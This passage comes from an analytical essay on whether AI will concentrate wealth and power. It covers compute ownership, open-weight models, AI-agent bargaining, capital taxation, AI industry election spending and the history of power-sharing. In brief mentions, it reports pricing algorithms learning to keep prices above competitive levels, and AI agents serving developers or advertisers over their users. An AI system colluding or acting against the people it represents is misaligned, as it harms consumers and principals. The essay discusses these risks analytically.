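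Revenue, however, is becoming more concentrated, at least among young companies. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers 34 startups with close to $80 billion in annual revenue, according to Developments Today's *The AI market is growing fast and narrowing at the top*. The figure excludes Google, which isn't a startup, so it overstates the two companies' share of the whole market. This concentration is compatible with OpenAI's loss of its near-monopoly, because OpenAI lost ground mostly to a handful of others, and the companies that build applications on top of the leading models earn little by comparison.

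Compute is more concentrated than it was. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

The owners and the main users are partly different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and OpenAI may not have been ahead of DeepMind. No lab led the next by as much as the two-to-one lead in the table above. The gap between these labs and everyone else is much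 larger. When the writer of the newsletter Interconnects joked that an OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100 equivalents, researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI were shocked.

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and outsiders don't see everything that such work produces. Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, as unreleased. Low public prices are therefore little guide to the advantage a company gets from systems it keeps to itself. A company could sell an older model to everyone at cost and use a better one itself to design chips or trade shares. Few outsiders can check how far companies do this.

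### When everyone can analyse, who can act?

Equal access to the best models might still not give people equal power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that AI makes capital the main barrier to profiting from public information. Information is cheap to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. In the past, people could still earn a living from public information because it was difficult to interpret. An analyst who understood shipping records, for example, could spot a neglected port before others did. Once everybody has an AI model that reads those records equally well, the advantage goes to whoever has the money to buy the port.

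Vincent and colleagues go further and describe a "capital singularity", in which investors discover that larger pools of capital make better use of the same knowledge, so they merge their money and hand decisions to a few people or AI agents. The larger pools then earn more, which attracts more money. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not settled whether large funds outperform small ones. They expect AI to give large funds the advantage, but they support this with reasoning rather than measurements.

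This conclusion seems too strong. If many rich buyers see the value of the port, they bid up its price and the profit goes to the present owner, as it did with the land in the earlier model. Cheap analysis also helps lenders. A bank that once couldn't justify two days of work on a $20,000 loan could assess it in seconds, so people with good plans and no savings might borrow more easily. But a lender still wants security or a share of the profit, and people with only analysis to offer no longer have a skill that others will pay for.

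### The case for diffusion

Competition has already passed much of the gain from cheaper AI to buyers. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, credits open-weight models with much of the fall in the price of matching GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Developers publish the parameters of these models, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has a reason to credit them, but its explanation is plausible because a company can't charge much for something a competitor gives away.

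Open-weight models also lag the closed ones by only a few months. The newest measurement comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who counts the time between each open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Most of the other lags were between two and six months. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Fable 5.2.

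Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, and six to seven for cybersecurity in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the lag in cybersecurity had fallen from between six and ten months to between four and seven. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't obtain. This suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. All these figures would be higher if they included models that companies keep to themselves.

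A lag matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every year, a model four months behind has about four-fifths of the leader's capability. If it doubled every month, as it might in the boom that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the leader would be 16 times as capable. A lag also matters more for some tasks than others. Someone who wants a contract checked only needs a model that is good enough, and @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports the analysis firm RedMonk's view that open-weight models became broadly useful between April and July 2026. A model that would have been excellent a few months earlier is less help to a bank under attack from a better one.

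The strongest evidence for the diffusion of power is that small actors can now do work that used to require specialists. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This shifts power towards people with little money, though not in a reassuring way. Defenders also benefit. When Hugging Face was attacked, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so the company used a GLM model, @IT reports.

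A user who has a model's weights may still lack the machines to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In September, the leading open model scored only three points below the leading model overall on one index, but the best open model that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. Small users can rent the large open models from many competing hosts, which protects them from a single owner but not from a shortage of machines.

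This kind of diffusion also depends on choices by a few companies and governments. Meta used to publish its leading models but kept Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a tighter licence than K2. In July 2026 the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models. @IT reports that China backs its open-weight developers partly through an $8 billion state fund, as part of a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If Beijing decided that secrecy served that aim better, the lag could lengthen quickly, because the models already published would stay available but become outdated.

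### Cheaper bargaining and Olson's problem

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that cheap AI could strengthen scattered people against organised interests. He builds on Coase's claim that a polluter and its neighbours could strike a private deal if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, the transaction costs of finding each other, agreeing terms and enforcing them usually exceed what any one neighbour stands to gain. Krier proposes that everyone have an AI agent to do this work. Legal help that costs $10,000 today might then cost pennies.

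In one of Krier's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the pollution. In another, homeowners hold out for absurd sums when a developer wants to build. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer for the group. If the deal closes, every owner gets the same price, so an owner who exaggerates gains nothing and risks losing the sale.

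The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such coalitions rarely form. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tariff would bring three manufacturers $20 million each and cost ten million households $10 each. Lobbying for it costs $5 million, so any one of the manufacturers would profit even if it paid the whole bill. The households would lose $100 million between them, far more than the manufacturers would gain, but none of them will spend much effort to save $10. Each would also enjoy the lower prices if others fought the tariff, so each has a reason to leave it to them. A small group therefore tends to prevail over a large one when each of its members has much more at stake.

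Krier's agents would remove the first obstacle, the cost of organising. The manufacturers would gain much less from this because three companies can already organise easily. The second obstacle, free riding, shrinks when taking part costs almost nothing, but it returns whenever members have to give up something substantial. The factory example partly avoids free riding because residents who join the deal receive money. If the residents wanted clean air instead, everyone would breathe it whether or not they had helped.

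Small groups would also find new uses for agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Such algorithms might let sellers keep prices high even when there are too many of them to organise a cartel themselves.

Krier concedes several limits. Somebody must first decide whether the factory has a right to pollute or the residents have a right to clean air, and that choice determines who pays. Poor residents may sell their rights for little because they need the cash. A government can also break its promises, since no court stands above it. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute blog, which published the essay, added that the rich might have better agents. Even an excellent agent may also serve its developer, a platform or an advertiser, as Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent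 Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

### A landlord and 400 tenants

Suppose these last problems are solved, and a landlord and its tenants have equally good and equally loyal AI lawyers. The landlord owns 20,000 flats. The 400 tenants of one building each pay $1,500 a month, including a $100 fee that their leases don't allow. (All the figures are invented.)

Before AI, a landlord could overcharge 400 tenants by $1,200 a year each and count on none of them paying a lawyer $10,000 to recover the money. Now all 400 can bring a claim for almost nothing. The landlord can spend a hundred times as much on its own AI lawyer, but if the lease is clear, extra argument soon stops helping it. Cheap action helps the weaker side here because the tenants had a good case and lacked only an affordable way to bring it.

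Courts may still slow tenants down. If suing costs every tenant in the city only pennies, claims will multiply, but judges will still have limited time to hear them. The landlord holds the disputed $480,000 a year until a judge rules, so it loses less from a long wait than the tenants do.

Now suppose the landlord wants to raise the rent by 20% and the law allows it. Both AI lawyers will conclude that the increase is legal, so the result depends on which side would be harmed less by having no deal. If all 400 tenants withheld their rent, the landlord would lose $600,000 a month, about 2% of its income if its other flats bring in similar rents. It could borrow to cover that for years, whereas a tenant who loses the dispute has to find another home.

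AI agents would still help the tenants act together. Each could sign a pledge that takes effect only if 300 others sign, so nobody risks striking alone. But the landlord's agent could within seconds offer private discounts to the 150 tenants most likely to give in. Tenants might tell their agents to reject any increase above 5%, since a negotiator who seems less desperate usually gets better terms. The landlord can tell its agent to be just as stubborn, and Hadfield and Koh warn that such contests could destroy the gains both sides were bargaining over.

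The tenants might try to buy the building instead. Their AI lawyers could value it and draft the offer in an afternoon, but at $200,000 a flat they would need $80 million. Vincent and colleagues' argument fits this case well, because the tenants know everything the landlord knows and lack only the capital.

Tenants' best chance may be to change the law on rents. They greatly outnumber landlords in a large city, and AI agents could tell every one of them when the council votes, what the proposal would cost them and which members oppose it. The easier organising that Krier describes could do most here to overcome Olson's problem. But this depends on councillors needing tenants' votes, and premises 4 and 5 give reasons to doubt that rulers will always need them.

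## Whether wealth would keep concentrating

Premise 3 is that wealth gaps like the one between that landlord and its tenants would keep growing. Trammell and Patel make the fullest case for this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. In Piketty's account, inequality grows because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI and robots can replace workers.

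### Why accumulation has limited itself

Capital here means everything productive except labour, from a barber's scissors to a car plant. Until now, people have had to operate it. A worker gets little from a third hammer, so as tools pile up, each new one earns its owner less. Employers also compete for the people who can operate the machines, which pushes wages up. An owner who saves more may get richer, but also lowers the return on everybody else's capital and raises workers' pay.

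Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own the oases. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more, but if all the owners keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and the people who drink it benefit.

There is good evidence that capital and labour have depended on each other in this way. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines do not easily replace workers in the American economy as a whole. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although it recently reached 44% in American business outside farming.

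Full automation would end this pattern. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines would be plentiful and could make everything people value, or a close substitute for it. Some people might still work for high wages, but the owner of a thousand robots could put another thousand to work without hiring anybody, so the extra robots would no longer push up pay.

### The capital share, worked through

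Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build their analysis on one. With only capital and labour, it is

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)L^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is the weight on capital. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ% more machines per worker. If each input earns what it adds to output, the capital share is α(K/Y)^θ, which equals

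αk^θ / (αk^θ + 1 − α),

where k is capital per worker, set to 1 at the start.

Suppose α is 0.3, so owners start with 30% of income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 2, θ is 0.5 and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the capital share rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.7), or about 58%. If the elasticity is 0.5, θ is −1 and the share falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.7), or about 4%. The table shows the incomes for an economy that started with an output of 100.

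| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (before the increase) | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 137 | 6 | 131 |
| 1 | 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 2 | 58% | 272 | 156 | 115 |
| Infinite | 81% | 370 | 300 | 70 |

If the owners have ten times as many machines, they earn a fifth of their old income at an elasticity of 0.5, like the owners of the oases, and five times their old income at an elasticity of 2. Workers also gain at 2, though much less, and their pay stays the same even under perfect substitution. But the formula may overstate how well workers would do, because it only adds machines of the existing kind. New machines that take over tasks people used to do can push wages down.

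Growiec and colleagues use a fuller version that separates hardware from the thinking that directs it, which people or AI can supply. If AI can do all the essential thinking, hardware becomes the scarce input and its share of income rises towards 100%. Income from AI software might rise sharply for a while, but its share of total income eventually falls towards zero. Lasting fortunes would then belong to the owners of chips and robots rather than to those who own only models. If some essential tasks still need people, labour keeps a stable share of income however good AI becomes at the rest.

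### Who owns the capital now

A rising capital share makes incomes more unequal only because people own unequal amounts of capital. Inequality in ownership is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is half the average gap in wealth between two people picked at random, divided by the average wealth per person. If a tenth of the population owned everything in equal parts and the rest owned nothing, the coefficient would be 0.9.

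Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares, and the poorer half own 1%.

They expect share ownership to matter more than wealth in general, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in houses. A cheap house doesn't help build robots or run data centres, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich will compete for, like a beautiful beach. The land beneath it might become valuable, but someone who wants land can already buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana for the price of a median American house.

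Small savers also can't easily buy into the companies that may grow fastest. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel think this is mainly because technology that outsiders find hard to value has become more important, so only large investors can afford to examine a company properly before buying. Trammell later sounded less worried in a June 2026 interview with Patel. He pointed out that private companies account for well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He guessed that AI would make it cheaper for companies to go public, and that ordinary people would find it easier to own a share of the whole economy.

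### What would keep the gap growing

If everybody saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising past the point where it would otherwise settle, because saving rates and returns will differ from person to person.

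Unequal saving is the more dependable of the two drivers. Suppose two families each own $1 million in a fully automated economy and earn 20% a year. The first reinvests four-fifths of its income and the second reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 16% and 10% a year. After 50 years, the first family is 14 times as rich as the second. In today's economy, the first family's factories would have raised the wages of the second family's children, but fully automated factories would not, because they would need no workers.

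Wealthier investors can earn higher returns because some investments have fixed costs. A $50,000 investigation of a private company equals 0.1% of a $50 million stake but all of a $50,000 one. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. New companies have partly offset this advantage, because their founders have often become richer than their investors. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that investors own.

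Large fortunes have also shrunk because heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away. Family trusts already limit what heirs can spend, and AI trustees might follow a founder's instructions more faithfully than human trustees do. A few families that held on to their fortunes would be enough to keep wealth concentrating, even if most of the rich went on squandering theirs or giving them away.

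The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and know-how for workers who previously had little of either. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce no longer attracts investment in machines, and each country's income depends mostly on how much capital it already has. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

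### Would labour's share really vanish?

Trammell and Patel expect that the owners of robots will eventually receive all income. The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share can keep rising without reaching 100%. Even when machines replace workers easily, labour's share approaches zero only if capital grows without limit, and people stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the cost of owning them. Albrecht assumes that savers want a return of about 3% a year for postponing their spending, and that AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out. An additional machine would then have to earn 33% of its price each year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, people would stop accumulating capital, perhaps when its share of income was 70% or 80%.

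The robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example easily meets this condition, since it pays for itself in less than six months. But that is while robots are scarce, and Albrecht's point depends on what the trillionth robot would earn. Shortages of land or energy could well lower its return. However, the progress that makes last year's robot obsolete also makes its replacement cheaper, so a 30% loss of value deters investment less than it seems to.

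The dispute over whether capital's share of income would reach 100% matters less for inequality than for economic theory. Even if the share stopped at 70% and everyone earned the same wage, income could still be very unequal. If capital income were as unequal as stock ownership is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.9, the coefficient for all income would be 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, which equals the South African record.

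In the same interview, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *Organizing Intelligence*, argued that labour might keep a large share for a different reason, which is that people value some services partly because a human provides them. A patient might be happy for software to do everything except deliver the diagnosis. In one experiment, Imas and colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. People who were told that a person had made the only copy offered much more than those who were told that AI had made it. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human print fell a lot, but offers for the AI print stayed the same. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

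If machine-made goods became so cheap that people stopped wanting more of them, spending would shift towards human work. Computing is a partial precedent. The world's stock of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling.

Trammell answered by imagining an economist in medieval Mongolia who is told that automation is coming. The economist might have expected people to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend everything on singers. Instead, machines gave people new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell also argued that people's wants differ. Someone who hopes to fill the Moon with machines will save more than someone who mainly wants good restaurants, and after enough years the first person owns most of the wealth and decides what the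 economy produces. Imas agreed that this follows if some people want wealth for its own sake, but thought that tycoons usually want admiration and end up spending their money on things such as libraries.

Nobody has the data to settle this, as Imas acknowledged. The art experiment shows that people will pay extra for human work today, but not how they would divide an income a hundred times larger. Even if Imas is right, a large labour share would spread income more widely than it spread control. Nurses and dancers might be very well paid while a few families owned all the data centres, mines and robot factories.

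### Would property survive?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but finds several of their unstated premises hard to believe. They assume that people rather than AI systems will keep owning most capital, and that courts and governments will respect private property on any scale, even the ownership of galaxies. Their remedy also requires a government that can still tax the owners. Much smaller changes have often overturned property rights, and Mowshowitz sees no reason that machines smarter than everyone should be bound by a property deed from 2025.

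This objection is serious against a forecast about the next century, but much weaker against a warning about power in the next few decades, when today's courts and share registers will probably still exist. Even if property rights did collapse, wealth would not necessarily spread. It would go to whoever controlled the machines and weapons at the time, and they might be fewer than the shareholders they replaced.

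Trammell and Patel think it should be possible to keep democracy without valuable labour. They argue that people can have power because they are able to cause destruction, as well as because they are needed for production. AI might spread that ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. A society could perhaps give its members enough of this leverage to demand a say without endangering everyone. Zvi agrees with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who replied that ordinary people's capacity for violence would become as useless as their labour, so threats would stop working. Such threats would also give rulers a strong reason to watch everyone closely.

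### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is the one Piketty proposed, a global tax on capital, or at least on capital income, with rates that rise steeply with wealth. They call it "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". They especially like taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

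They admit that the tax would discourage saving, as any tax on capital does. At present, less saving lowers output but has little effect on long-run growth, which depends mainly on new technology. In an automated economy, growth would come from building more machines, so less saving would slow growth permanently. They would accept this to limit inequality, and they note that there would no longer be any need to reward hard work.

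Albrecht thinks workers would pay much of the tax as long as they still had wages to lose. Suppose a government takes half of all capital income, and savers insist on the same return after tax as before. Firms then pay twice as much to use each machine, so they use fewer machines. In the economy from the table, with an elasticity of 1 and no wear and tear, capital eventually falls by 63% and output falls from 100 to 74. Wages fall from 70 to 52, the owners' income after tax falls from 30 to 11, and the tax raises 11. Even if workers receive all of the tax revenue, they have 63, less than they started with.

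In this example the tax reduces inequality but also makes workers poorer, which may explain why Albrecht and Zvi argue about different things. Albrecht says the tax doesn't help workers, and Zvi replies that redistribution obviously can reduce inequality. Zvi adds that worrying about wages makes little sense once machines have replaced all labour. Such a society would be rich enough to keep everyone in great comfort with a very small tax, provided somebody could enforce it.

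Albrecht also sees a contradiction in the proposal. Explosive accumulation requires capital that flows freely to wherever it earns most, whereas an effective tax requires capital that can't escape. These requirements would conflict if all savers behaved alike, but someone who reinvests 80% of their income whether the return is 20% or 10% can both build an enormous fortune and bear the tax. Trammell and Patel expect such savers to end up owning nearly everything.

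The main alternative is a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests it as the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), recommends taxing final services but not productive capital, although taxing the resources that advanced AI systems accumulate may become desirable later. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving. But owners who never spend their fortunes would never pay it. The tax could give everyone a decent income and still do little about power, because ownership could go on concentrating.

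Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital or giving everyone a share of it. Under universal basic capital, each person receives a share of the country's capital that they can't sell, and the income from it grows with the capital stock. In their model, a tax on AI tokens would reduce inequality only for a while, because software's share of income shrinks. Imas prefers a capital stake to a basic income because people who live on a state payment depend on whoever holds office. Choosing the assets is difficult, since today's leading AI company might be worthless in ten years.

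A capital tax also requires countries to cooperate, which automation would make harder. Factories that don't need skilled workers can go anywhere, including the high seas and space. Faster growth also lets owners shift their wealth abroad more quickly through new investment alone. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. Holding twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax would take around a decade at a 5% return, but less than a year at a 100% return.

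In 2010 the United States forced Switzerland to give up bank secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. A tax haven full of robot factories might be far harder to threaten, because its economy could soon outgrow those of the countries trying to punish it. Taxing land and minerals would avoid this problem, since nobody can move them to a tax haven, but they earn only 5% of world income, which is too little to fund much redistribution.

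*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) tested several of these taxes in a computer model of many households with different returns on their wealth. Wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a basic income barely changed it. The model allows for avoidance and for about 2% of household shareholdings to move abroad for each percentage point of tax, in line with studies of recent wealth taxes. If Trammell and Patel are right about mobility, more wealth will move abroad than those studies suggest. Wossnig also found that a wealth tax on residents can't fix the problem in a country whose AI belongs to foreigners, who come to own about 70% of the country's capital in that version of the model.

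If a global tax proves impossible, Trammell and Patel suggest smaller measures. Governments could help small investors pool their savings, or push fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. They could also make the rich spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. Zvi thinks a spending rule would mostly cause enormous waste. He also thinks it would be hard to define, because building a rocket, for example, could count as an investment or as spending on a hobby.

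### Would social mobility freeze?

Trammell and Patel predict that wealth gaps will widen among the rich as well as between the rich and everyone else. Rudolf Laine makes a related prediction, that people's places in the wealth ranking will become fixed. At present, exceptional talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX became far more successful. Once the best engineer is an AI system, anyone with enough money can run a thousand copies of it. Talented people without money then lose the one advantage that let them overtake people who had it, and a family's position depends on what it owned when the change came.

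Scott Alexander answers Laine in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. His best argument is that voters, who tolerate great fortunes now because capitalism makes them richer, might support higher taxes on immortal billionaires who do nothing. If taxes pushed the return on wealth (Piketty's r) below the growth rate of the economy (g), old fortunes would shrink relative to the economy. Alexander considers this fairly likely, provided that no AI company or group of companies becomes strong enough to overthrow the government.

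Alexander also suggests that inheritance could break up fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. But he doubts this would matter much, because some of the rich would choose not to divide their wealth. Settling space might make inequality less noticeable, since the galaxy has 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires. People could live among neighbours about as rich as themselves and never meet an owner of star systems.

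One of Alexander's examples supports Laine more than it rebuts him, because it shows that thrift can put some ordinary people far ahead of others while bringing them hardly closer to the richest. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000, and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of that income has $25 million a year later, 500 times the yearly income of a neighbour who saved nothing. But a person who began with $1 billion now has $1 trillion, 40,000 times as much as the saver.

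### What wealth buys in politics now

Zvi wouldn't mind some people owning galaxies if everyone else had a thousand times what they have today, but he worries that great wealth turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to improve their gadgets. Graham now concedes that some of them tilt elections, pay for pardons and buy news media.

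Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI will do more harm because it has arrived in a country where a handful of billionaires already have enormous political influence. He says the damage would probably have been limited in the America of the 1950s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strict competition law. Wealth at the top, he writes, is now far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He describes a loop in which low taxes on capital and weak regulation create great fortunes, which then help keep taxes low and regulation weak. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz makes this case at greater length in *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, *Are Capitalism and Democracy Fundamentally Incompatible?*, he argues that free-market policies and monopolies built on new technology have enriched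 many people but created inequalities that harm workers, and that capitalism and democracy now seem at odds.

The November 2026 elections were the first American elections in which the AI industry spent heavily. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light regulation, had raised $125 million by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had its own group.

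Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so these totals are weak evidence of what the money achieved. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

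The closer contests suggest that money has little influence when voters are paying attention. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Groups linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat that had looked safe. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

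Leading the Future's best-known success came in a primary, where fewer people vote. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Bores lost even though Public First had spent $15 million to help him. The result may still have frightened other politicians, but OpenAI's staff protested in response, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported the state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Some of the network's advertising doesn't mention AI. One of its first advertisements praised a Texas candidate as a Trump conservative and referred only to investment in American technology. Such advertising can win a candidate's gratitude, but it doesn't change anyone's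 mind about AI.

Money probably has more effect after the election. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible presidential veto. As NDTV Profit points out, a donor therefore needs far fewer allies to stop a law than to pass one. This favours people who already own a lot, since they mostly need things to stay as they are. A global tax on capital would have to pass many legislatures, and its opponents could badly weaken it by blocking it in one large country to which owners could move their capital.

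## Why rulers shared power in the past

Laws that tax or protect great fortunes have no effect unless officials and soldiers carry them out. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern the many when the many are stronger. He answered that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". People obey because they think the government serves them well enough, or because they accept its right to rule and other people's property rights. He thought fear couldn't be the foundation, because a tyrant without followers has only his own strength and can't threaten people far away.

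Hume wrote that a despot, such as a sultan of Egypt, could drive harmless subjects about like animals but still had to persuade his guards. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu sent the army against demonstrators, and the army changed sides. Six months earlier, Chinese troops had obeyed a similar order at Tiananmen Square, and the Communist Party still governs China. The Romanian and Chinese examples both appear in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006).

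Premise 4 assumes that rulers shared power in the past because they needed other people. Dean Ball of OpenAI quotes Hume and warns that automation could end that need. The assumption combines rulers' need for people's work with their need for people's obedience, but these two needs have had different effects.

### Revolt, promises and the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why a rich elite that held all political power would give the vote to people who would use it to tax the rich. In their model, the poor can revolt and seize the elite's property, but only in occasional crises, such as a depression or a lost war. The elite could respond by taxing itself and handing out the money while keeping power, but the poor have little reason to accept this because the elite will stop paying once the crisis has passed. Extending the vote solves this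 problem, since the poor majority then sets future taxes.

In the model, the poor don't need the vote if they can threaten revolt most of the time, because the elite rarely has a safe moment to break its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, got a welfare state decades before it became a democracy in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote earlier.

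The 2000 paper leaves out the elite's other option, which is to fight. The book adds it. (In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson also posted a correction to the paper; the inequality here comes from the book.) Suppose the elite makes up a share δ of the people and receives a share θ of all income. If the poor won't believe its promises, it prefers repression to democracy when

κ < [τ(θ − δ) + δC] / θ.

The cost of repression, κ, is the fraction of income the elite loses by using force. τ is the tax rate the poor would vote for, and C is the fraction of all income that the tax wastes, for example by discouraging investment. The right-hand side is the fraction of its income that the elite would lose in a democracy. It is less than τ unless the tax wastes everything it takes, because rich citizens also get an equal share of the revenue.

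In an invented country of 100 people, total income is 1,000. An elite of 10 people earns 55 each, and the other 90 earn 5 each. A revolt would destroy 52% of the economy and leave 480 for the 90 rebels, or 5.33 each, so the poor would gain by revolting. If the poor could vote, they would choose a tax of 20%. The tax would raise 200, of which 50 would be wasted and 150 shared equally among all citizens. Each poor citizen would then have 5.50, which is more than a revolt would bring. If the elite instead keeps power and promises the same tax, and the poor think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, the promise is worth only 5.25 to each of them, and they revolt.

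| Outcome | Each member of the elite | Each other citizen |
|---|---|---|
| No change, if nobody revolts | 55.00 | 5.00 |
| Successful revolt | 0 | 5.33 |
| Poor get the vote | 45.50 | 5.50 |
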